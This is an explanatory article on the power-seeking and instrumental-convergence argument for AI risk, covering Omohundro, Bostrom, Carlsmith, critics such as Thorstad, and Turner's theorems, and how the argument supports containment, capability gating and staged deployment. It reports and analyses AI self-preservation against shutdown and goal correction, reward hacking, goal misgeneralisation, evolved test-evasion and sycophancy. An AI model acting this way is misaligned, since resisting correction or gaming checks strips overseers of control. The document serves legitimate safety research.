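# Power-seeking and instrumental convergence as grounds for AI containment, capability gating and staged deployment

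## What is the power-seeking argument, and what is it used to justify?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of ultimate goals, so agents with very different goals may pursue the same means. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers apply it mainly to power. The power-seeking argument is that if power helps with almost any goal, a capable AI system might try to gain or keep it at the expense of the people who built the system, even though nobody meant it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the underlying idea its standard form between 2008 and 2014, and it has since become one of the main reasons for fearing a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some people also use the argument to justify restrictions on AI. Because nobody can yet reliably check what goals a capable system has, they argue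 that developers should limit what the system can reach, which abilities it may gain or use without safeguards, and how quickly it comes into wide use.

### The argument in its plainest form

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions according to their expected results. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) counted AlphaGo as roughly this kind of system because it plans its moves using a model of the board game Go. He excluded thermostats and forest fires, although both tend to bring about a predictable result.

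An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it get something else it values. Money is an instrumental goal for most people because they want it for what it buys.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing capacity, legal authority and influence over other people are all forms of it. Carlsmith suggested thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent ranks highly. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power. Much of it is harmless, as when an assistant program asks its user for access to a calendar. The worry is about power-seeking that nobody authorised and that reduces human control.

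The best-known illustration comes from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot has a single final goal, to fetch the coffee. It can predict that no coffee will arrive if someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen. Any plan in which it stays on therefore scores better than one in which it does not, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal. The robot does not need to fear death or feel hostile towards the person reaching for the switch. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paperclips.

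### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) set out to refute the assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot and derived its drives largely from one another, starting with self-improvement. If a system can alter its own software or hardware, it has a strong reason to look for a better algorithm, because the improvement will help it at every later moment of its existence. A botched change will also last, and the worst kind would alter the system's goals unnoticed, so the system has reason to study itself closely before it changes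 anything. It also has reason to make its goals explicit, so that the changes its later versions make will serve the goals it has now.

Omohundro's next step came from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable the agent finds it. A rational agent in the economists' sense then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

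where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to an outcome if it takes the action, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Omohundro relied on a theorem according to which an agent that does not behave as if it followed this rule is open to exploitation: it can lose resources and get nothing in return, by its own standards. He imagined someone who would rather be in Memphis than in New York, rather in New York than in Chicago, and rather in Chicago than in Memphis. Such a person could drive round in circles for ever, spending time and energy without ending up any better off. Competition in markets and in nature removes irrationalities of this kind only where a rival is currently exploiting them. A system that redesigns itself can search for all of them in advance, and Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come ever closer to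 the economists' model.

In that model, an agent will protect its utility function, because it judges every proposed change by the utility function it has at the time, and a future self with different goals will nearly always do badly by that measure. Omohundro's example was a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. He allowed three exceptions: an agent might have an odd utility function that refers to its own contents, delete parts of the function that it never expects to use to save storage space, or add a taste for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attack. He also warned that designers must word the goal carefully. If the chess robot's goal is to raise the number in its internal register of games won, it can raise the number directly and stop playing.

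The last two drives, self-protection and acquiring resources, are the simplest to derive. A robot can't play chess once it has been switched off or destroyed. With more space, time, matter and free energy, it can play more or better, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to the off switch: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, but that audience members at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

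### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom separated two claims that Omohundro had not distinguished. He named the first the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. In Tarsney's summary, it holds that there is no intrinsic relationship between how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately values. An agent that is superb at finding means to its ends might have either human welfare or making paperclips as its final goal. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to become good.

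The other thesis is instrumental convergence. For Bostrom, an instrumental goal is convergent if reaching it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. Critics dispute this inference from a goal being useful to agents pursuing it. Together, the two theses imply that an observer who knows only that an agent is intelligent knows nothing about its final goals, but can still say something about which instrumental goals it will pursue.

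Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a list of such goals, which follows Omohundro's closely. Carlsmith set it out with a reason for each:

- Self-preservation, because an agent's continued existence tends to promote what it is trying to achieve.
- Goal preservation (Bostrom's term is "goal-content integrity"), because a goal is likelier to come about if the agent goes on pursuing that goal and no other.
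- Cognitive improvement, because a better thinker tends to succeed more often.
- Technological development, because control over stronger technology is useful for most purposes.
- Resource acquisition, for the same reason.

A simple experiment at the AI company OpenAI illustrates the last item. Researchers trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Carlsmith recounted that both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and that the hiders learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. He added that it was unclear how much planning to attribute to the players, and that the trainers had not tried to discourage the behaviour.

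Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about power itself in their papers, as Tarsney observed. Later writers grouped survival, resources and intelligence together as forms of power, on the grounds that each enables an agent to do more. Mathematicians and philosophers have since tried to prove theorems about power in this general sense.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report remains the most explicit attempt to set out the steps between an incentive to seek power and a disaster. He concentrated on systems with three properties, which he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They also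 have strategic awareness, meaning these models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

His six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes the earlier ones are true. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, supplied the labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which works from the version in a 2025 book chapter.

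1. *Possibility.* It becomes technically possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. *Power-seeking.* Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. As a measure of high impact, Carlsmith suggested more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
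5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the premises before it, so the probability of the whole scenario is the product of all six. Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65 per cent and the whole scenario roughly 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the numbers subjective and highly unstable, and hoped readers would debate the premises instead. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection, and Thorstad took his version of the argument from there.

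Instrumental convergence matters most in the third and fourth premises, where it links misalignment to power. A system is misaligned if it has goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would not want. Most conceivable misalignment has little to do with power. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, serves only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but engineers can step in and correct the fault. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when the engineers tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith claimed that when a system plans strategically in pursuit of a faulty objective, misaligned behaviour tends to include power-seeking "in general and by default". He offered this as an empirical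 generalisation and accepted that exceptions are possible in principle.

### From the danger to the measures

None of the six premises is a policy recommendation, and Carlsmith explicitly did not address what anyone should do to lower the risk. Using his conclusion to justify restrictions on AI systems requires the further claim that developers cannot determine, before they deploy a capable agent, whether it has goals that would lead it to seek power. Tarsney counted a similar claim among the premises that any argument from power-seeking to catastrophe requires, although he was unsure how hard alignment will be.

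The claim rests on two difficulties. The first is that developers train modern AI systems rather than building them part by part. They choose the architecture, the training process and the criteria for success, but the resulting system is in many respects a black box, which they have to investigate through further experiments. The second is that an agent may have reason to do well in those experiments. If it has problematic goals and passing a test would help it achieve them, one should expect it to behave well in the test, just as an agent with good goals would.

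An old case from computer simulation illustrates the second difficulty. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any organism that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to pass some of the time. Carlsmith cited the episode as a rudimentary example of his concern. It is rudimentary because blind selection produced the effect without any planning by the organisms.

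The remaining reason for restrictions is the harm a mistake could do. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking agent might also work against the people trying to stop it, and might become harder to stop as its power grows. Carlsmith compared the situation to storing an engineered virus, where engineers cannot count on learning from a series of accidents as they did with aircraft and bridges.

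If motives are hard to verify and errors are hard to reverse, it makes sense to turn to things that developers can control more directly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes motivation selection, which shapes what an agent wants so that it would not misuse whatever power it has, from capability control, which limits what it can do, whatever it wants. Carlsmith instead distinguished control of a system's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances, the first of which corresponds to Bostrom's motivation selection. He used X for the set of inputs, meaning situations as the system encounters them, on which its objectives do not lead to unintended power-seeking. Designers have to make X as large as they can, and then they and other decision-makers have to keep the system inside it. If X covered every physically possible situation, no further limits would be necessary, but the smaller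 X is, the more they have to rely on such limits.

The founders of the argument doubted that limits would work permanently. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and he thought the remedy was to design its goals carefully. Bostrom said in a 2015 talk that nobody should be confident of being able to "keep a superintelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever". Carlsmith saw a role for limits on capability, but he asked whether a strategy that succeeded at one level of ability would help people find another that still works at the next. On these views, restrictions give people time to learn how to shape an agent's goals or find out what they are.

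### Containment, capability gating and staged deployment

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent on a computer without internet access. Even if the agent is a brilliant hacker with every reason to break into a bank, it can't reach the bank. Employers limit people in a similar way. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a company hires a contractor called Bob, who would like more money. The company pays Bob for his work but does not give him access to its bank account.

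Bob might learn to get into the account by himself, and an incentive that had no effect while he lacked the skill would then begin to matter. Capability gating addresses this part of the danger, the agent's ability. Once a system reaches a set level of ability, called the capability threshold, the developer makes further training, use or release conditional on safeguards. For example, a company might decide in advance that if a new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, it will not release the model until outside specialists have confirmed that thieves could not copy it and that monitoring would catch an attempted intrusion. The company can apply this rule without knowing whether the model would ever want to break into anything, because the rule depends only on the model's ability, which the company tests during training.

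Staged deployment means widening a system's users, permissions or tasks step by step, with a review before each step. A firm might first let an AI agent draft replies to customers for its own staff to check. If the records raise no concerns after some months, the agent may send routine replies by itself and, after another review, issue refunds up to a small sum. This limits how many people and situations the agent is exposed to, and how much depends on its conduct, before anyone has seen how it behaves. The reason, as Carlsmith noted, is that unintended power-seeking is easier to avoid the more closely the conditions of use resemble those in which people have already seen the system behave well. The firm extends the agent's situations only as fast as it gathers evidence that they lie inside Carlsmith's set X.

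A developer who rejected every one of Carlsmith's premises could still have reasons to adopt all three measures. Keeping a model on a disconnected computer makes it safer from thieves, restricting access to its hacking ability keeps that ability from human criminals, and releasing it slowly catches ordinary defects while few customers depend on it. Someone who accepted the premises could also doubt that the measures would work against a sufficiently capable agent.

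## If power is useful, will agents pursue it?

Bostrom moved from the observation that some goals would be useful to many agents to the prediction that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad separated the two, and added a much stronger prediction that he thinks an argument for catastrophe must also establish. Applied to power, his three claims are:

- *Goal Realization.* Power would increase the chances of an agent achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
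- *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad noticed that several recent writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

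### Why usefulness is not enough

Few people dispute Goal Realization, but *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2025) questions the support for it. Anyone who claims that power promotes an agent's goals must explain what promoting a goal means. Sharadin examines the view that it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, as well as a rival view, and argues that neither supports the conclusions people draw about the dangers of AI. Most critics accept that power is useful and ask what follows from that.

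Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. We can consider goals one at a time when assessing Goal Realization, but Goal Pursuit is about agents, and an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

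*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation, which may help with one goal in an agent's set without helping with the set as a whole. Suppose an office assistant program wants to finish a report and to do what the staff ask. Staying on helps with the report. If the staff tell it to shut down, its choice depends on how much weight it gives each goal, and we can't infer that from the usefulness of staying on.

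Catastrophic Goal Pursuit goes further because it concerns how much power an agent would seek and how much it would harm others to get it. Nearly everyone pursues some money, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail and partly because most find ruling the world rather unappealing.

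The bank example works because a person's scruples about robbing the bank outweigh the money, but it gives us no reason to think that an AI agent will have scruples. Thorstad claims that the burden of proof falls on defenders of the argument, who must show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Defenders usually try to show this with what he calls the argument from misalignment.

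### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad reconstructed the argument from the work of Carlsmith and others. Its premises are that humanity will soon build and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would be likely to pursue things such as power to a catastrophic degree. The conclusion, called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is supposed to follow from these premises.

The term "misaligned" is too broad for this argument. An agent that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, since nobody wanted it to have that preference. If the term includes cases like this, the premise about deployment is almost certainly true, but there is no reason to expect a disaster from the agents it describes. The argument works only if misalignment means something much worse, and Thorstad suggested two possibilities.

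Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gives each paperclip a value of 1 and the disempowerment of humanity a value of −10. It would disempower humanity to make eleven more paperclips. Thorstad calls this *catastrophic underweighting*, because the agent gives far too little weight to the harm. Now suppose the agent gives the disempowerment of humanity a value of minus one billion. It would still disempower humanity if doing so let it take over the world's factories and make two billion more paperclips. Thorstad calls this *rapid swamping*. The agent does care about the harm, but it can feasibly achieve enough of its other goal to outweigh it.

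One reason developers might build an agent like this is reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes to earn more. Developers can rarely write exactly what they want as a formula, so they reward something measurable that usually accompanies it.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to race the other boats round the course. A reward given only at the end of a game teaches an agent very little, because the agent can't tell which of its earlier moves helped, so trainers often add rewards for useful steps along the way. In CoastRunners, the agent earned these rewards by hitting targets along the route. It found a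 small lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it did this instead of finishing the race. The training had succeeded in making the agent good at earning the reward, but the agent could earn it without racing.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation that comes to light when conditions change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys. There were many chests and few keys in training, so picking up a key was nearly always a step towards opening a chest. When the researchers moved the agents to a setting with many keys and few chests, the agents turned out to have the goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests. During training, agents with both goals would have behaved in much the same way as agents with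 only the goal of opening chests, and earned much the same reward.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connected this to power. Training that rewards an end also rewards the reliable means to it, so the agent may come to want the means for their own sake. If power is a means to almost everything, an agent that cannot distinguish means from ends might come to want power as Langosco's agent wanted keys. Power would then be a final goal, and the agent would keep wanting it even when it was no use for anything else. Omohundro and Bostrom had not relied on this possibility.

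The last part of the argument is that developers may not notice, because trained systems are hard to inspect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave the example of a single artificial neuron that stores information about both dogs and cars. Thorstad acknowledged that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would also have little reason to announce its plans.

### Would a system that understands people make these mistakes?

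Thorstad accepts that rewards will sometimes be wrong, that goals will sometimes misgeneralise and that some of these faults will go undetected. But he denies that anyone has shown the faults will be severe enough to cause catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. The boat racer and the key collector were simple systems that had no concept of what a race or a chest was for and had only the reward to guide them.

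Language models are trained on much of what people have written about what they want. Thorstad tested whether a model could tell what people meant by a badly worded goal, using a famous example of Russell's in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this as its only aim. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that its purpose would be to end suffering and save lives. It also rejected collecting keys while ignoring chests. Thorstad concluded that a capable system can take a badly worded goal and see that people did not mean it to pursue that goal at all costs.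 He added that as systems become more capable and train in more varied conditions, the range of likely misgeneralisations should narrow, as it does in people.

This is a good reply to the story about tumours. If a system understands instructions in ordinary language as well as GPT-4o does, its developers do not have to rule out every absurd reading in advance.

But GPT-4o's ability to recognise a monstrous plan and explain what is wrong with it doesn't show how it would act as an agent with laboratories and a deadline. OpenAI trained the model to give answers that people find acceptable, so we should expect it to refuse in a conversation whether or not the same considerations would guide its actions elsewhere. Thorstad's own remark about systems that keep their plans to themselves also applies here. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a system could be very good at moral reasoning and still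 not be motivated by its conclusions.

There is also some evidence that language models can learn something other than what their developers intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cited InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training was meant to make it give helpful answers to harmless questions. When researchers asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained. It had apparently learned to be helpful whether or not the question was harmless, and it seems unlikely that this happened because it didn't know people disapprove of theft. They also cited a finding that language models trained on human approval tend to tailor their answers to what they expect the user to think, which requires a fairly good understanding of people.

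Neither case is close to a bid for power, and Thorstad is right that no known example of misgeneralisation is as misaligned as the argument requires. But the examples do change the worry. A capable system probably won't misunderstand its instructions as badly as Russell imagined, but it might understand them fully and still give them too little weight. Talking to the system about hypothetical cases is a poor way to find out whether it does.

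### Agents that do not maximise

Another objection is that the argument depends on an unrealistic picture of an agent. Omohundro assumed that a sufficiently advanced system would come close to maximising expected utility, because anything else would leave it open to exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this reasoning. In Harris's summary of his work, Bales rejects three claims that would together make AI behaviour predictable: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do.

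Omohundro's traveller, whose circular preferences keep them driving between three cities, can end up worse off for certain. But maximising expected utility requires continuity as well as non-circular preferences. Continuity means roughly that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome for a good enough chance of something better. Someone who refuses every such risk, however tiny, violates continuity and so is not an expected utility maximiser. They may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion danger, which is perhaps foolish, but nobody has devised a way to exploit them through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

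It is also hard to predict much about an agent just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Tarsney, who used expected utility theory in his own analysis, pointed out that it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. An agent that ranked being shut down promptly above everything else could still maximise expected utility. He called the theory "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he is sceptical that optimisation will weed out every agent that does not conform to it.

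So Omohundro's economics does not prove that advanced agents must seek power. The prediction may still be right, because an agent can find power useful without maximising anything. People are not strict expected utility maximisers, yet many seek money and influence. An agent only has to have an aim, make plans, and notice that wider access or more computing capacity would help. Tarsney expects developers to build such agents deliberately, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

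Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more hopeful about what those agents will be like. A language agent is a program built around a large language model, with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. The program records what the agent observes, has the language model make a plan based on the stored beliefs and desires, and acts on it. In one experiment, researchers placed a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville, gave each a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals, and had the language model plan each agent's next day from its important memories.

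This design bears on each part of the argument from misalignment. Developers can state the goal in a sentence instead of turning it into a numerical reward. The agent's ends are written down separately from its plans, which should help it avoid confusing the two, and people can read the files to find out why it did something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimated the benefit, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of thinking) arrives. They started from Carlsmith's estimates for the last four of his six premises (0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95), which multiply to about 10 per cent. They thought that the rise of language agents should reduce this figure by roughly a factor of ten.

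That reduction seems too large. A language agent still behaves as though it has desires and makes plans to satisfy them, so power may be as useful to it as to any other planner. The file of desires contains only what someone wrote in it or the program added, but the language model that interprets the file was trained, and the InstructGPT case shows that training can instil something other than what the developers intended. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader asked about attacks on the underlying model and recalled that an earlier researcher, worried about this in a related design, had found only solutions with significant drawbacks. Goldstein has since co-written a much gloomier assessment. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defended the claims that AI systems will form goals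 that conflict with human ones, that instrumental convergence suggests they will seek power and self-preservation, and that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record.

### The timing problem

Of the items on Bostrom's list, goal preservation makes the others hardest to correct. If an agent seeks too much power because its goals are faulty, its developers could change those goals, unless the agent has reason to stop them. Southan, Ward and Semler argued in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require the agent to stop them.

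Southan and his co-authors distinguished means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a means that one of its goals requires. Suppose an agent abandons a goal on Monday and does nothing to achieve it on Tuesday. By Tuesday it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. They concluded that the agent is never means-irrational.

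The natural response is that the agent made its mistake on Monday. A critic argued this in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal, and she knows that the wall will then never be finished. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

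The paper calls this the delay objection. It accepts that an agent should not normally throw away the means it will need later, but makes an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself. If an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal when the goal goes unachieved. The critic replied that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to one's goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that keeping the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall.

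Another participant put the disagreement into symbols, writing *s*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ for the agent's present values, and Vₜ for its values at time *t*. An agent that tries to maximise the expected total of V₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times judges the whole future by its present values, and it will usually resist having them changed. An agent that tries to maximise the expected total of Vₜ(*s*ₜ) judges each future moment by the values it will have then. It will not protect its goals, but the participant pointed out that it would have reason to change them at once into goals that are very easy to satisfy.

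The critic has the stronger argument about Marian, at least if having a goal includes wanting it achieved in the future. A further reply may come from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea, discussed in Andreou (2023), that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. Neither Tenenbaum nor Andreou was writing about this problem, but if Tenenbaum is right, Marian might be irrational over the two days even if nobody could say exactly when.

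Southan's conclusion is also more modest than it first appears. In the online discussion, he granted that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. He denied only that rationality alone forbids AI systems from abandoning their goals, and did not predict that they will. One participant suggested that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that is not. Southan found this plausible, but said it relies on assumptions about what AI systems will be like, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any superintelligence. The timing problem also doesn't affect survival or resources in the short term, since an agent that wants to make paperclips today has a reason to acquire metal today, whatever it may want next week.

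### What remains of the prediction

If an agent makes plans and has an aim that more power would serve, it has a reason to seek power. None of the objections refutes this, but other considerations can outweigh the reason or remove it. The agent may care more about doing what its users ask, have an aim so modest that more power would add nothing, or expect the attempt to fail. In Thorstad's bank example, he still has a reason to rob the bank, since he would like the money. The example shows that almost everyone can have a reason of this kind and very few will commit robbery.

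One can be concerned about a particular agent without believing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If an AI agent broke into a company's network to get more computing capacity for its task, humanity would keep its power, but the company would have good reason to wish someone had restricted the agent. Evidence of such behavior would support Goal Pursuit but would not resolve Thorstad's doubts about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

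How strong a reason a system has to pursue power depends on the goals it acquired in training, including how much weight it gives to human control when that conflicts with the task. Two systems might be equally intelligent, plan equally well and give the same answer about curing cancer, yet one would hand back its access when asked and the other would look for a way to keep it. Some researchers have tried to avoid this dependence on goals by proving that power-seeking is likely for most goals an agent could have. Thorstad thinks their theorems fall short, and Tarsney found the general claim partly true but of limited use for prediction.

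## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

If most possible goals gave an agent reason to seek power, developers would have cause for concern before they knew anything about a particular system's goals. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, and several colleagues tried to prove something of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines power formally and proves that in environments with a certain structure, most goals favour keeping options open. They presented the finished version at a conference in 2021, and nearly all later power-seeking theorems build on it. No one has shown an error in the proofs, but there is dispute over what "most goals" means and whether the result has any bearing on real systems.

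### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

A simple example is a robot at its desk that can either shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it spends one step saving its files and then turns off. If it stays on, it spends one step in a corridor and then enters the kitchen, the library or the workshop. The model has seven states. Four of them, off and the three rooms, are end states, which the robot can never leave.

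A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The agent may care less about later rewards than earlier ones. A reward *t* steps ahead is therefore multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its full amount. A reward of *r* at every step, starting now and continuing forever, adds up to *r*/(1 − γ), which is 10*r* when γ is 0.9.

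A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. The optimal value of a state, V\*(*s*), is the discounted total reward an agent collects if it starts in *s* and follows an optimal policy.

Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for saving files, 0.6 for being off, 0.2 for the corridor, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three rooms. The reward at the desk is the same either way, so it can be left out. With γ at 0.9, an end state that the robot reaches in two steps has a total weight of γ²/(1 − γ) = 8.1. Shutting down is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 8.1 × 0.6 = 5.31, and staying on and going to the best room is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.66, so the robot stays on. With γ at 0.2, the weight of the end state falls to 0.05. Shutting down is then worth 0.13 and staying on 0.08, so the robot shuts down. The next step now has more weight than the end state,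 and saving files has a higher reward than the corridor.

Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what the optimal policies had in common, whereas engineers normally choose a reward function and then look for a good policy.

### Measuring power

They started from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If a reward function stands for a goal, V\*(*s*) measures how well an agent in state *s* can achieve it, and the average over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve goals in general. With two corrections, this gives their definition:

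POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where E is the average over whatever distribution of reward functions one has in mind. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't do anything about that reward. The factor in front turns a total that would grow without limit as γ approached 1 into something like a reward per step.

In this example, each of the robot's states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Once the robot is off, V\* is R(off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(off), which averages 1/2, so the power of being off is 1/2. For the corridor, the same steps leave the highest of the three rooms' rewards. The highest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the power of being in the corridor is 3/4. Both figures hold at every discount rate.

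How often the robot should stay on requires a separate calculation. As γ nears 1, the single steps of saving files or crossing the corridor stop mattering, and the best action is the one that leads to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and staying on leads to three of them, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. The corridor's power is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence, since power is an average reward and not a probability. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the two actions are equally likely to be optimal.

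### What "most" means

The figure of 3/4 depends on drawing the rewards in one particular way. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not, so they counted permutations. They took an arbitrary reward function and shuffled its numbers among the states in every possible way. They say a property holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions have the property as have its opposite.

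To keep the count small, this example shuffles only the rewards of the robot's four end states. Being off starts with a reward of 4, and the three rooms start with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. These rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being off gets the 4 in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. With γ near 1, staying on is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 cases, even though the original rewards favored shutting down.

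This definition requires only half the cases, because "at least as many" includes a tie. It also gives every shuffled version the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that designers might be more likely to specify some versions than others.

### The two theorems

Thorstad picked out two of their results as the core of the paper. One compares how much power an agent has in different states, and the other compares actions.

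*States with more options have more power.* Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns everything an agent could do from state *s*′ into things it could do from state *s*. Then *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ for most reward functions, at any discount rate.

*Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Suppose one action leads to region A of the environment and another leads to region B, and the agent has no other way into either region. If A contains such a relabelled copy of B, then the action leading to A is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the action leading to B, again at any discount rate.

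The robot meets both conditions. Swapping the label "saving files" with "corridor" and "off" with "kitchen" turns the one future that follows from shutting down into one of the three that follow from staying on. The proof applies the same swap to rewards. If shutting down is better under a reward function, exchanging the rewards of the relabelled states produces a reward function under which staying on is better. Each reward function that favours shutting down has its own partner that favours staying on, so those favouring shutting down can never outnumber those favouring staying on.

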